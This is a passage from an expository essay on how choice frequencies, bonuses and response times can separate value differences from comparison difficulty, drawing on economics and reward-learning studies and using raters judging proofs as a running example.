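In economics, an exclusion restriction is an assumption that a variable affects one quantity and not another. Suppose a developer adds notes to every proof that make it easier to check. Raters then choose C over A 88% of the time instead of 62%, and C over B 82% instead of 59%. The logistic ratios rise from 0.5 to 2 and from 0.375 to 1.5. If we assume as an exclusion restriction that the notes don't change the value differences, then the notes have cut both difficulties to a quarter.

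The analyst learns this without knowing the value differences, because they cancel out. For the same reason, she cannot learn the differences from the notes. To measure values, she would also need to know how difficulty compares across pairs with the notes present, for instance that it is the same for every pair.

The restriction fails if raters like the notes for their own sake. Suppose only C has notes, which are worth 2 to raters but make its proof no easier to check. C then leads A by 6, the ratio rises to 0.75 and raters choose C 68% of the time. An analyst who trusted the restriction would wrongly conclude that the notes had reduced the difficulty by a third. She can test the restriction by asking raters to choose between C with notes and C without. If the notes have no value to raters, their choices should split evenly.

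In Tversky and Russo's rectangle experiment, shape plays the part of the notes, because it affects how hard it is to compare areas but not which area is larger. He and Natenzon fitted their model to 3,744 choices from it. They separate each difference between two rectangles into a part that goes with value and a part that only makes the comparison harder. For one pair with the same area difference, the second part was 0.053 when the shapes matched and 0.269 when they didn't, about five times as much. (The paper's text names the pairs the wrong way round, but its own numbers and the inmates' choices leave no doubt about the direction.)

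Shubatt and Yang ran a similar test on preferences, with 151 participants. Most preferred safe lotteries, such as a 94% chance of $4.75, to risky ones, such as a 19% chance of $23.50. But when participants stated how much money each lottery was worth, they valued the risky ones more on average. When they stated what chance of winning $24 would be as good as each lottery, they valued the safe ones more.

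The lotteries stayed the same, and only the unit of comparison changed. Shubatt and Yang suggest that when people find an option hard to compare with a list of prices, they place it near the middle of the list. A small chance of $23.50 is hard to compare with sure amounts between zero and $23.50, so people value it too highly. It is easier to compare with chances of winning $24. They found the same reversal with delayed payments. These results don't show that chances are the better unit, because in their model someone indifferent to risk would give biased answers in both.

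A related approach varies which attributes people see. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) models how choice frequencies depend on both the options and the attributes shown, and the model can be identified from only a small part of such data. Hiding an attribute changes more than difficulty, though, because people can't give weight to what they can't see.

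### Limited planning

Some choices are hard because the chooser has to think several steps ahead. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) replace the general noise term with an explicit procedure, such as a search through possible moves, that stops after a certain number of steps. They call this number the inference budget and estimate it together with the chooser's goal.

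Suppose an agent in a maze heads for an orange star rather than a blue one, but switches to the blue star when the orange one takes more search to find. If the length of the best route hasn't changed, limited search can explain the switch but Boltzmann choice can't, because its choice frequencies depend only on the true values of the actions. The maze's layout works as an exclusion restriction because it changes how hard the better goal is to find but not what it is worth.

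Jacob and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents that searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead and preferred some of a maze's five exits to others. The method recovered these search budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44% of moves exactly, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. But the agents followed the same procedure that the method assumes. Jacob and colleagues suggest that the remaining errors came entirely from wrong estimates of the rewards, so the experiment is better evidence that the method can recover budgets than that it can recover goals. Some of the errors may be unavoidable, because the agents chose partly at random.

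The gains on human data were small or absent. In a game where one player describes a colour so that another can pick it out, the model identified the target 84.0% of the time when budgets varied with the players' skill, compared with 83.9% for a Boltzmann version. When budgets varied with the difficulty of the colours, the model did slightly worse, at 82.7% compared with 83.5% for the Boltzmann version. In chess, it predicted 44.2% of moves, compared with 43.6% to 43.8% for a model without variable budgets.

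The chess budgets were plausible, since they rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed per move. But Jacob and colleagues assumed the players wanted to win, and estimated the value of positions before estimating the budgets. The chess results therefore don't show that the method can separate an unknown goal from an unknown budget.

A model of the procedure can also predict errors that ordinary noise doesn't produce. Suppose raters look for the flaw in a proof, pick the right proof if they find it, and otherwise judge by layout alone. They must find the flaw in about a quarter of cases to choose C over A 62% of the time. They would then choose C over B only about 34% of the time, because those who missed the flaw would mostly choose B for its better layout. The raters actually choose C over B 59% of the time, so this procedure can't be the whole explanation.

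### When the features or the distance are wrong

A model with the wrong features can still give a precise estimate. Suppose two shops sell versions of a product. The first charges £5 less for the product but £3 more for shipping, and the second sells a better version. The buyer adds price and shipping together without effort, so she weighs a £2 saving against better quality, which is worth £4 to her. Under the L1 model, the ratio in favour of the second shop is (4 − 2) / (4 + 2), or one third.

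An analyst who knows the link function can infer this ratio from the buyer's choices. But if he treats price and shipping as separate attributes, he counts differences of £5 and £3 where the buyer sees a single difference of £2. If the quality is worth q, his formula for the ratio is (q − 2) / (q + 8), so from a ratio of one third he would infer that q is £7. This estimate is wrong, and more data of the same kind would make him more certain of it.

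He could discover the mistake by offering products that differ only in price and shipping. A buyer who adds the two together would choose the lower total as reliably as she chooses anything, which is 91% of the time with the link function from the phone-plan data. If she treated them as separate attributes, she would choose it only 70% of the time. Shubatt and Yang prove that choices can reveal which features people combine in this way. He would also have avoided the mistake if choices had split evenly between the shops, because the distance has no effect when the value difference is zero.

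Other misfits can be detected without a special experiment. Si notes that many models that derive difficulty from distances between attributes satisfy moderate transitivity, so a clear violation within one person's choices would count against all of them. If a neural network predicts choices much better than a model does, the model is also missing something. Shubatt and Yang's model, for example, does not capture 30% of the predictable variation in phone-plan choices. This gap doesn't show whether the error is in the values or the difficulties. A small gap wouldn't prove that the model has separated values from difficulties correctly, because a wrong separation can predict the same choices.

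The most serious misreading, mistaking differences in taste for difficulty, may be undetectable in pooled data. He and Natenzon show that their formula also describes people who never make mistakes but give the attributes different weights. If the weights follow a normal distribution across the population, their average replaces the value weights and their variation replaces difficulty. He and Natenzon apply this reading to published estimates of car demand, in which the weight on acceleration has a mean of 2.8 and a standard deviation of 4.6, implying that about 27% of buyers would prefer less acceleration.

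The maths answers fit this reading too. Suppose raters' weights on layout have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.85, and their weights on a correct proof are independent of these, with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 12.8. If raters make no mistakes, they choose B over A 88% of the time, C over A 62% and C over B 59%. But then 38% of raters would prefer a wrong proof to a right one, which is hard to believe. A similar split over an answer's length or tone would be plausible.

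## Choices in which some or all of the value is known

A single choice frequency determines the ratio of the value difference to the comparison difficulty, so an analyst who knows either the difference or the difficulty can calculate the other. Some researchers therefore use tasks in which they set the values themselves, for example by paying people for correct answers. Others leave the values unknown but improve one option by a known amount and see how much the choice frequency changes.

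### When the experimenter sets the value

Suppose a developer pays raters 4 units for choosing the correct proof, C, over A, and the raters care only about the payment. If they choose C 62% of the time, the ratio of value difference to difficulty is 0.5, so the difficulty is 4/0.5 = 8. Every choice of A is a mistake, because any rater who understood both answers would prefer C. Tversky and Russo's rectangles and Shubatt and Yang's phone plans were tasks of this kind.

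Choices with known values measure difficulty only for those choices. To learn what people want in other choices, the developer has to assume that those comparisons are equally hard. She can then calculate the value difference by multiplying the difficulty measured in the known choices by the ratio of value difference to difficulty estimated from the unknown ones. If the unknown comparisons are twice as hard, the true value differences are twice as large as she calculates, and she can't detect this from the choice frequencies.

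Enke and Shubatt (2023), in *Quantifying Lottery Choice Complexity*, applied this idea to gambles. They studied how often people fail to identify the lottery with the highest expected value, a question whose right answer doesn't depend on a person's attitude to risk. They used the errors to build an index that predicts the error rate for any set of lotteries from its features. The most important feature is excess dissimilarity, which is roughly how much the lotteries' payments differ beyond the difference in their averages.

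In Shubatt and Yang's example, two options are each worth $2.44 more on average than a risky lottery. One is another lottery with similar payments, and the other is a sure $9. The distance to the similar lottery is $2.74, an excess of only $0.30 over the difference in average value, while the distance to the sure $9 is $6.84, an excess of $4.40. By this measure the sure $9 is much harder to compare with the original lottery, although it looks like the simplest of the three options.

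Enke and Shubatt then applied the index to about a million decisions in 11,000 problems where people chose the lottery they wanted. Choices were substantially noisier in the more complex problems, and they report that complexity explained a larger share of the estimated errors than closeness to indifference did. For lotteries, then, hard comparisons seem to matter more than weak preferences. This result depends on how the errors were estimated, since nobody knows which lottery each person really preferred.

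They also found that complexity can make people look risk averse when they aren't. Suppose someone cares only about average payoffs. A gamble pays $2 more on average than a sure payment, but it is hard to evaluate, so she chooses it 60% of the time. An analyst who assumes all choices are equally noisy will conclude that she values the gamble barely more than the sure payment, and so must dislike risk.

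The index was useful for questions other than the ones it came from, which is some evidence that errors carry over. But this evidence is about which problems are noisier. To calculate a value difference, we also need the size of the difficulty to carry over, and it may not, because people choosing for themselves may never try to work out an average.

### Lotteries without the risk

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, had the same people value some options whose value to them was known and others whose value was unknown. He described each lottery as 100 boxes of money. In one lottery, 90 boxes held $25 and 10 were empty. The lottery paid the contents of one box opened at random, while its "deterministic mirror" paid the average of all the boxes, or $22.50 for certain. The mirror looks like the lottery but involves no risk, so valuing it at anything other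 than $22.50 is a mistake.

In the main experiment, 184 people recruited online completed 12 lottery tasks and their 12 mirrors, in random order. In most of the tasks, they went down a list of sure amounts and marked where they would switch from the boxes to the money.

With the lotteries, participants showed the usual "fourfold pattern", in which people value a small chance of a gain above its average payoff and a large chance below it, and do the reverse with losses. They also gave losses more weight than gains. Prospect theory, the best-known descriptive theory of risky choice, attributes these results to distorted probabilities and an aversion to losses. Summed across the tasks, the same participants' fourfold pattern was 97% as strong with the mirrors as with the lotteries, and their apparent loss aversion was 80% as strong.

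Participants who showed these patterns more strongly with lotteries also tended to show them more strongly with mirrors, with a correlation of 0.62. Only 14% showed them with lotteries but not with mirrors. Oprea concludes that much of what economists interpret as a taste for or against risk is a systematic mistake people make because the boxes are hard to value.

This conclusion would count against the assumption that people usually choose what they prefer. If someone regularly values a small chance of $25 more highly than she would on reflection, she may choose it over a better sure amount more than half the time, which noise with a median of zero could not produce.

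Oprea varied the experiment in several ways. Using 4 boxes instead of 100, which makes the arithmetic easier, barely changed the results. In a version with 113 students and incentives five times as high, the fourfold pattern was 82% as strong with mirrors as with lotteries, and loss aversion was 54% as strong. Changing how participants stated a value affected their answers about four times as much as removing the risk did.

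### The dispute over the mirrors

Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, reanalysed the data and blamed the results on a confusing design. Three quarters of the participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions. The rest mostly valued mirrors at their average and lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

Uri Simonsohn argued on the research-methods blog Data Colada that careless answers resemble the pattern prospect theory predicts. People who answer carelessly tend to choose values away from the ends of the price list, which are too high for a small chance of a gain and too low for a large one. In Oprea's studies, 21% of participants valued a 10% chance of $25 more highly than a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier studies by other researchers. Even among participants who made no comprehension errors,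 the figure was 12.4%.

This effect can be large. Suppose four fifths of people value every mirror correctly and the rest pick a random point on a list from $0 to $25. The average value of 10 full boxes is then $4.50 instead of $2.50, and the average value of 90 full boxes is $20.50 instead of $22.50. The medians are still correct. Careless people are probably careless with both lotteries and mirrors, so they would also contribute to the correlation between the two.

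In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answers that the result disappears only because his critics switched from means to medians. Among participants who made no comprehension errors, the mean value given to the mirrors still differs from the correct value in every task he analysed, and the correlation with lotteries is about as strong as before. He adds that the comprehension questions were meant to train participants, and that errors fell sharply as they went through them.

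He also points out that about 75% of the departures from the correct value go in the direction of prospect theory. But random answers on the list from $0 to $25 would err in that direction 90% of the time for 10 or 90 full boxes and 75% of the time for 25 or 75. The direction of the errors therefore can't show whether people were systematically using a mistaken rule or just answering carelessly. The correlation is better evidence for Oprea, though Wu (2025), in *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*, announced a revised critique that attributes the correlation to noisy answers too.

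Sohn (2025), in *New Comment on Oprea (2024)*, also blames random answers and reports that values were much closer to the average among people who passed a basic test of consistency. Sohn also reports that 55% of participants valued 90 boxes of $25 below 10 boxes. This is so far above Simonsohn's 21% that the two figures almost certainly measure different things.

Offering a choice between two options avoids the problem with the price list, because careless answers then pull the frequency of each choice towards one half. George Wu, one of the critics, ran an experiment of this kind. According to Simonsohn, people in it took more risk with unlikely gains than with likely ones when they chose between lotteries, but not when they chose between mirrors. Oprea cites an experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which choices between two options were nearly identical for mirrors and lotteries. Until someone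 explains why these results conflict, we can't use the mirrors to tell how much of the usual behaviour towards risk is error.

Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that people can make these errors without risk but objects to what Oprea infers from them. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who devised prospect theory, never presented the pattern as rational or thought it was confined to risk. Wakker argues that a tendency can be part of people's risk preferences even if it also appears in riskless choices. They disagree partly because Oprea uses "preference" for what is good for the chooser by her own standards, which is what the value u means here, while Wakker uses it for what her choices reveal, mistakes included. In a short reply to the blog post, Oprea says that his paper doesn't reject prospect theory as a description of behaviour.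 Neither Oprea nor Wakker thinks an adviser should take the fourfold pattern as a guide to what someone wants.

### Learning a planner from known rewards

In reward learning, any reward function fits someone's behaviour if the planner can be anything, which is the problem behind the no-free-lunch theorem. Known values can help with this. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to learn the planner from tasks with known rewards. They then held the planner fixed and searched for the rewards that best explained behaviour in new tasks.

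The tasks were mazes on a 14-by-14 grid, in which seven squares carried a positive or negative reward. One simulated demonstrator planned optimally, and the others each had a bias, such as seeing only a few steps ahead, giving in to small rewards along the way, or underestimating the risk of slipping off course. Each also had a noisy version that followed the Boltzmann rule. The network learned from 7,000 mazes with known rewards, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. Shah and colleagues scored it by how much true reward an optimal planner would collect if it planned using the inferred rewards.

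| Method | Share of the maximum reward, average over demonstrators |
|---|---|
| Planner learned from known rewards | 89.5% |
| No known rewards, planner starts out near-optimal | 85.0% to 86.4% |
| Demonstrator assumed to be Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Demonstrator assumed to be optimal | 67.0% |
| No known rewards and no starting assumption | −3.9% to 2.6% |

The ranges cover two ways of training. The last row is consistent with the theorem, because the method recovers practically nothing without an assumption about the planner. Yet one of the two methods in that row correctly predicted 72% of an optimal demonstrator's moves in new mazes, compared with 62% for the method with known rewards. Christiano's warning that we may learn little about people's goals from a model that predicts them well applies almost exactly here.

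Known rewards helped most with noisy demonstrators who gave in to nearby rewards. With these demonstrators, the method collected about 98% of the maximum reward, compared with 75% to 77% under the assumption of Boltzmann choice. But learning the planner with a neural network lost some reward. When the demonstrator was optimal, the network recovered only 86.9% of the reward, while an exact planning program recovered 98.1%. Shah and colleagues consider this loss larger than the benefit of learning people's biases, and suggest combining data with what we already know about those biases.

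The score is also a lenient test for our question. As Shah and colleagues point out, a system that finds the best square in the maze can do nearly as well as possible by going there and staying. It can do this without estimating how much better that square is than the others, but a developer weighing proofs against layout needs to know how much better one option is than the other.

### What has to carry over

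All three studies rely on people making the same errors in choices where the value is known as in choices where it is not. Shah and colleagues explicitly assume that the demonstrator plans in the same way in sufficiently similar environments, and they call this a strong assumption. Their simulated demonstrators satisfied it by construction, so the experiment shows how much known rewards help if the assumption is true. It might fail with real people, because they often have special habits for particular kinds of task.

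The dispute over the mirrors is largely about whether they confused people more than ordinary lotteries do. If they did, errors with mirrors exaggerate the errors in lottery choices. Tasks with known values can also be too easy. A developer who wants to know how hard it is to check proofs will probably use proofs that she can check herself, and these may be easier to check than research-level mathematics. If she measures a difficulty of 4 where the true figure is 8, she will estimate C's lead over A as 2 instead of 4.

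She can partly test the assumption on tasks where the value is known, by measuring difficulty on one kind and predicting errors on another. Accurate predictions would make it more plausible that the errors also carry over to tasks where nobody knows the value, but she can't check that directly.

### Adding a bonus of known size

In the second design, the developer doesn't need to know the value of either answer. She first records how often raters choose C over A. Then she offers them a small payment whenever they choose C, and records the frequency again. Let v be C's lead over A, c the difficulty and m the value of the bonus. If the bonus adds to C's value and changes nothing else, the ratios behind the two frequencies are

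r₀ = v/c and r₁ = (v + m)/c.

Subtracting the first from the second removes v and leaves m/c. The two unknowns are therefore

c = m / (r₁ − r₀) and v = m r₀ / (r₁ − r₀).

An analyst who knows the link function can calculate r₀ and r₁ from the frequencies, so she can now identify both the value difference and the difficulty. A bonus changes the frequency more when the comparison is easy than when it is hard. The table shows this for a bonus worth 1, the same as a good layout.

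| Explanation of the 62% | Value difference | Difficulty | C over A without bonus | C over A with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard comparison | 4 | 8 | 62% | 65% |
| Weak preference | 0.5 | 1 | 62% | 82% |

In the first row, the ratio rises from 0.5 to 0.625, so the formulas give c = 1/0.125 = 8 and v = 0.5/0.125 = 4. In the second row, the ratio rises from 0.5 to 1.5, so c = 1 and v = 0.5.

The developer doesn't have to know how much the payment is worth to raters, as long as it is worth the same in every pair. If she adds it to B in the comparison with A, the frequency with which raters choose B rises from 88% to 98% and the ratio rises from 2 to 4, so B's lead over A is worth one payment. C's lead over A is worth four payments, so she can conclude that a correct proof is worth four times as much as a good layout.

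This is the same calculation as in the small-improvement test, but printing a sum of money next to an answer seems less likely than improving its layout to affect how hard the answers are to compare.

Even so, estimates based on a small bonus are easily distorted. If the bonus makes raters slightly less careful, so that the difficulty rises from 8 to 9, the frequency with the bonus is 64% and the formulas give C a lead of 9 instead of 4. If the difficulty rises to 10, the bonus doesn't change the frequency. Sampling error is an equally serious problem. To estimate the difficulty with a standard error of 10%, the developer would need about 55,000 judgments with the bonus and as many without.

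A bonus of 8 would require far fewer judgments for the same precision, about 1,100 of each kind. The estimate would also be much less sensitive to difficulty, changing only from 4 to 4.8 if difficulty increased from 8 to 9. However, raters who can earn that much by picking C may stop checking the proofs.

The link function matters less. If the developer uses a normal link when the true one is logistic, then with a bonus of 1 she estimates C's lead as 4.05 in the first row of the table and 0.53 in the second.

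She can avoid the link function by paying raters to choose A and raising the payment until they choose each answer half the time. That happens when the payment equals C's lead, which is 4. As in Manski's example of the commuter, this only requires the noise to have a median of zero, and it works even if the difficulty varies with the payment. But the right payment is hard to find when the comparison is difficult. With a difficulty of 8, if the payment is off by one unit, raters choose one answer 53% of the time instead of 50%.

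### When raters trust the bonus more than their own judgment

So far the noise has had the same effect on the choice with or without a bonus. But a rater who can't tell which proof is right might decide she may as well take the bonus, because she knows exactly what it is worth and has only a vague impression of the proofs.

To model this, suppose that she sees C's lead over A with an error. Her impression is s = v + σε, where ε is standard normal noise and σ is its spread, which measures how hard the comparison is. Before looking, she expects the leads in such pairs to follow a normal distribution around zero with spread τ. Bayes' rule then tells her to shrink her impression towards zero, and her best estimate of C's lead is

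s × τ² / (σ² + τ²).

She adds the bonus m to this estimate and picks C if the total is positive. That happens when s is above −m(1 + σ²/τ²), so she picks C with probability

Φ(v/σ + m(1/σ + σ/τ²)).

Without a bonus, this probability is Φ(v/σ), the ratio formula with a normal link function and a difficulty of σ. Choices without a bonus therefore can't show whether people discount their impressions in this way. With a bonus, the probit index (the number inside Φ) rises by m(1/σ + σ/τ²). The first term, m/σ, is the effect from the simpler model. The second, mσ/τ², grows with difficulty, because the less a rater trusts her impression, the more she relies on the bonus.

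The table gives the rise in the index for a bonus of 0.2 when τ is 1.

| Difficulty σ | Rise if noise works as before | Rise if she discounts her impression |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.85 |

In the simpler model, a bonus always affects choices less when the comparison is harder. If people discount their impressions, the bonus has its smallest effect when σ equals τ and a very large effect in the hardest comparisons. When a rater learns nothing from looking, the simpler model predicts that she is equally likely to choose either option despite the bonus, while the discounting model predicts that she always chooses the option with the bonus.

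For the maths answers, suppose raters expect leads with a spread of 4. Matching the original 62% with a normal link then requires a σ of about 12.8 for the hard comparison and 1.6 for the weak preference. A bonus of 1 raises the frequency to 88% for the hard comparison and 85% for the weak preference. The order has reversed, and the two cases are now difficult to tell apart.

An analyst who sees 88% and applies the earlier formulas with a normal link will conclude that C's lead is about 0.35, although it is really 4. The formulas give vτ²/(σ² + τ²), which is how much better C seems to raters on average after they have discounted their impressions. Paying raters to choose A gives the same figure, because they split evenly between A and C when the payment is 0.35. When the payment is 1, C is still better for them by 3 units, but they choose it only 29% of the time. With a payment, the noise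 no longer has a median of zero.

Trying bonuses of many sizes on one pair would not reveal the mistake, because the index rises linearly with m in both models. Knowing τ is not enough either, because difficulties of σ and τ²/σ respond identically to a bonus. If τ is 4, C's lead could be either 4 or 0.39.

The analyst can discover that something is wrong with her model by comparing several pairs. In the example, the formulas would put B's lead over A at 0.96, C's lead over B at 0.27 and C's lead over A at 0.35. If these were true value differences, the first two would add up to the third, but they add up to 1.22.

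There is some reason to think people do discount their impressions. In another summary of the lottery project, Enke describes choices in complex problems as noisier and closer to people's prior expectations. Shubatt and Yang give a similar explanation for why people place hard-to-value options near the middle of a price list. A developer could find out how her own raters behave by combining the two designs. She would pay 4 units for finding the right proof, so that the value is known, and add the bonus to one of the answers. If the frequency rose from 62% to 65%, the simpler model would fit. If it rose to 88%, she would know that raters were relying on the bonus. She would still have to assume that they behave the same way when she doesn't set the value.

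### Inferring complexity from incentives

Gonçalves (2024), in *Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity*, proposes using a bonus to tell which of two problems is more complex. He wants a method that works when the analyst doesn't know the right choice, and he doubts that response times can provide one. The analyst pays people one extra cent for choosing a particular option in each problem. The more complex problem is the one where this changes the choice frequency more. The first table of bonuses implies the opposite, since the bonus there moved the choice frequency by 3 percentage points in the hard comparison and by 20 in the easy one.

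In Gonçalves's model, someone chooses between options a and b, and each is equally likely to be the better one. She gathers noisy evidence, which takes effort for as long as she continues, and stops when she is sure enough. A problem is complex if the evidence is weak compared with the noise. If she is paid a cent for choosing b, she needs to be slightly more confident in a before she chooses it. Gonçalves proves that the cent increases how often she chooses b by more when the problem is more complex, as long as she doesn't choose the same option every time. When a problem is simple, she usually ends up nearly certain, so a cent rarely changes her choice.

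His chooser knows the value of the cent and weighs it against uncertain evidence, as the rater does in the model where she discounts her impression. But for a single pair in that model, raising σ from 0.5 to 1 made the bonus less effective. The difference is that Gonçalves's choice frequency is an average over the cases where a is better and the cases where b is better. If we average the rater's choices over all the leads she expects, her estimates are spread around zero with a standard deviation of τ²/√(σ² + τ²), and she chooses the option with the bonus with probability

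Φ(m√(σ² + τ²) / τ²).

The probability that she chooses the option with the bonus always increases with the difficulty, σ. With τ at 1 and a bonus of 0.2, it is 59%, 61% and 80% for difficulties of 0.5, 1 and 4. If she did not discount her impressions, it would instead fall from 57% to 56% and then 52%. So the calculation is consistent with Gonçalves's rule for a large set of problems in which either option may be better, but the rule can fail for a single pair that raters judge repeatedly, such as C against A.

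He acknowledges that his proposal also requires people to recognise how complex a problem is. Someone who overestimates her grasp of a hard problem will give the cent too little attention. He mentions that an ongoing experiment with two colleagues supports the method, but he gives no figures from it.

The more serious limitation for telling a hard comparison from a weak preference is that the two problems must have equal stakes. Let the stakes, δ, be what the chooser gains by choosing a when a is better, plus what she gains by choosing b when b is better. In Gonçalves's model, a bonus of m raises by m/δ the confidence she needs before choosing a, so halving the stakes doubles the effect of a one-cent bonus. A strong response to the cent could therefore mean that the problem is complex or that she doesn't much care which option she gets. To rule out the second explanation, the analyst would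 need to know how much the choice matters to her, which is what the analyst was trying to learn.

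## Response times and stated confidence

A website that collects judgments can log how long a rater took to choose an answer. It can also ask how sure she is, or how much better the one she picked is. Many experiments have found that people decide faster when the options are further apart, so a quick choice of C over A might mean that C is much better. But a rater may also be quick because the comparison is easy, or because she has given up on checking the proof.

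### Which option is better

In *Time will tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer prove three theorems about what an analyst can learn from choices and response times together. As in other random-utility models, a person picks x over y when x's felt lead, the value difference plus noise, is positive. The larger the lead, in either direction, the faster she chooses. The *chronometric function* maps the size of the felt lead to her response time, and the analyst only has to know that it is decreasing.

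Theorem 1 concerns a single pair and assumes only that the noise averages to zero. Write ρ for ρ(x,y), and let F(x)(t) be the share of x choices that people make by time t. If

F(y)(t) ≤ [ρ / (1 − ρ)] × F(x)(t) at every time t,

then x is at least as good as y. Multiplying both sides by 1 − ρ gives a simpler version of the condition: at every moment, people have so far picked x at least as often as y.

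The table shows two ways in which 100 judgments of C against A could arrive.

| Time | C picked so far, case 1 | A picked so far, case 1 | C picked so far, case 2 | A picked so far, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 15 | 10 | 10 | 18 |
| 40 seconds | 38 | 24 | 35 | 30 |
| End | 62 | 38 | 62 | 38 |

In case 1, raters made 10 of the 38 choices of A within 20 seconds, so the left side of the condition is 0.26. The right side is (62/38) × (15/62) = 0.39, so the condition holds at 20 seconds. If it also holds at all other times, C is at least as good as A. In case 2, the left side at 20 seconds is 0.47 and the right side is 0.26. The condition fails, so the theorem supports no conclusion.

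The earlier example, in which x seems better by 1 on 60% of occasions and worse by 2 on the other 40%, shows why. Under the chronometric function, the choices of y would all be faster than the choices of x, because they come from larger felt leads. Quick choices of the less popular option are therefore a sign that the noise may be lopsided. Without such choices, felt leads of any given size favour x at least as often as y, so the average can't favour y.

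Benkert, Liu and Netzer generalise the theorem. In *Time is Knowledge* (2024), they report that slightly more than 60% of the inconsistent choices in Clithero's data reveal a preference by this test. They also mention a later study that applied the test to choices violating stochastic transitivity and found that a sizable fraction reveal intransitive preferences. For those choices, no single set of values is correct, however the analyst models the noise.

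The test assumes that a perceived advantage of a given size produces the same response speed whichever option it favours. This might not hold if raters pick tidy answers faster out of habit. Benkert and colleagues show that an analyst who knows roughly how large this effect is can adjust for it by comparing the choices of x made by time t with the choices of y made by a different time.

Theorem 1 gives the direction of the preference but not the cause of the inconsistency. If every felt lead is multiplied by 8, and each response time corresponds to a lead eight times as large as before, the choices and times stay the same. A value difference of 0.5 with a difficulty of 1 therefore produces exactly the same data as a value difference of 4 with a difficulty of 8. An analyst who already assumes symmetric noise learns nothing new about the direction either, because the theorem's condition then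 always holds for the better option.

### Comparing the speed of different pairs

Theorem 2 shows how to rank two options that people have compared only with a third. It assumes that the noise is symmetric, though its spread can differ between pairs, and that the same chronometric function applies to every pair.

Raters pick A over C in 38% of showings, so the analyst finds the time by which they have picked C in 38% of showings. They pick A over B in 12% of showings, so she finds the time by which they have picked B in 12%. The pair with the shorter time has the larger value difference. This works because, with symmetric noise, the felt lead exceeds twice the value difference exactly as often as it falls below zero. The time she finds therefore corresponds to a lead of twice the value difference, whatever the spread of the noise.

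Suppose the time in seconds is 40 divided by the felt lead. The true values give times of 40/8 = 5 seconds for C and 40/2 = 20 seconds for B. The analyst correctly concludes that C is better than B, although nobody has compared them. Applying the Bradley–Terry model to the same two pairs led to the opposite conclusion.

If she also knew the link function, she could separate value from difficulty completely. She could use the judgments of A against B to work out how long raters take at each felt lead, measured in units of B's lead over A. She could then convert the response times for C against A into felt leads. The centre of their distribution would be the difference in value between C and A, and the spread would be the difficulty of comparing them.

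This works only because the model makes the odd prediction that raters decide fastest where the noise is greatest, since more noise makes the felt leads larger in magnitude. In the illustration, the median time would be 39 seconds for A against B, which differ only in layout, and 4 seconds for C against A, where raters have to check a proof. Real raters are more likely to take five seconds over the layout and a minute over the proof. With those times, an analyst applying Theorem 2 would almost certainly conclude that B is better than C.

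Benkert and colleagues warn about this with an example from Tversky. People choose quickly and consistently between a trip to Paris and the same trip plus one dollar, but more slowly and less consistently between Paris and Rome. This is because the first choice is simpler, not because the dollar is worth more to them than the difference between the two cities.

*Time will tell* also recognises that a choice can be quick and accurate when the value difference is small. It argues that its model avoids the problem because each pair can have its own noise distribution. This is a good answer for choice frequencies and for Theorem 1, but not for comparisons of speed across pairs. If people always take the extra dollar, the felt lead is always positive and averages to the value of a dollar, so it is usually small. With a single chronometric function, the choice would then have to be slow.

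Theorem 3 adds the assumption that the noise has the same distribution in every pair, which lets an analyst predict the choice frequency for a pair she has no data on. Suppose people usually choose both x and y over z, and choose x over z more often than they choose y over z. The analyst finds the time by which people have picked y over z in half of all showings of that pair. The share of showings of x and z in which they pick x by that time is the predicted frequency of x over y. She doesn't need to know the link function, but the assumption about noise rules out differences in difficulty between pairs.

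### Evidence that builds up over time

In the *drift-diffusion model*, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978, response time comes from the process of deciding. The chooser accumulates evidence that starts at zero. It drifts towards the better option at an average rate μ, while random noise with variance σ² per second pushes it up and down. She picks x when the evidence reaches a boundary at a, and y when it reaches −a. The choice frequency is

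ρ = 1 / (1 + exp(−2μa/σ²)).

The mean time follows from a short argument. Evidence moves by μ per second on average, so its average position at the moment of choice is μ times the mean time. It ends at a with probability ρ and at −a with probability 1 − ρ, so this average position is also a(2ρ − 1). Therefore

mean time = (a/μ)(2ρ − 1).

Multiplying μ, σ and a by the same number only changes the scale on which we measure evidence, so it leaves both formulas and every individual choice and response time unchanged. Even the full distribution of response times therefore can't determine all three quantities, and the analyst has to fix one of them.

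Researchers usually assume that a is the same for every pair. Take two pairs in which people choose the better option 70% of the time, with mean times of 1 second and 4 seconds. Choice frequencies alone cannot distinguish these pairs. Since 2ρ − 1 is 0.4, the drifts are 0.4a and 0.1a, and the formula for ρ gives noise variances of 0.94a² and 0.24a². If drift measures the value difference, the preference in the fast pair is four times as strong, and the comparison is noisier.

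But people may be more cautious about some comparisons than others. If the noise is the same in both pairs and the boundary differs, the drift in the fast pair is only twice as large as in the slow pair. If the drift is the same, the boundary and the noise variance are both four times as large in the slow pair. All three accounts fit the choices and times perfectly.

Difficulty might reduce the drift instead of adding noise. A rater who struggles with a proof may extract less evidence from it per second. If the drift is [u(x) − u(y)] / c(x,y), and a and σ are the same for every pair, the choice frequency and the mean time both depend only on this ratio. Response times, like choices, then can't separate the value difference u(x) − u(y) from the difficulty c(x,y).

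This version of the model is at least testable, because pairs with the same choice frequency must have the same mean response time. It also implies that raters take only about 1.3 times as long to compare C with A as to compare B with A. If they take twelve times as long, something else must differ between the pairs, but the data don't show what.

### When people decide that more thought isn't worth it

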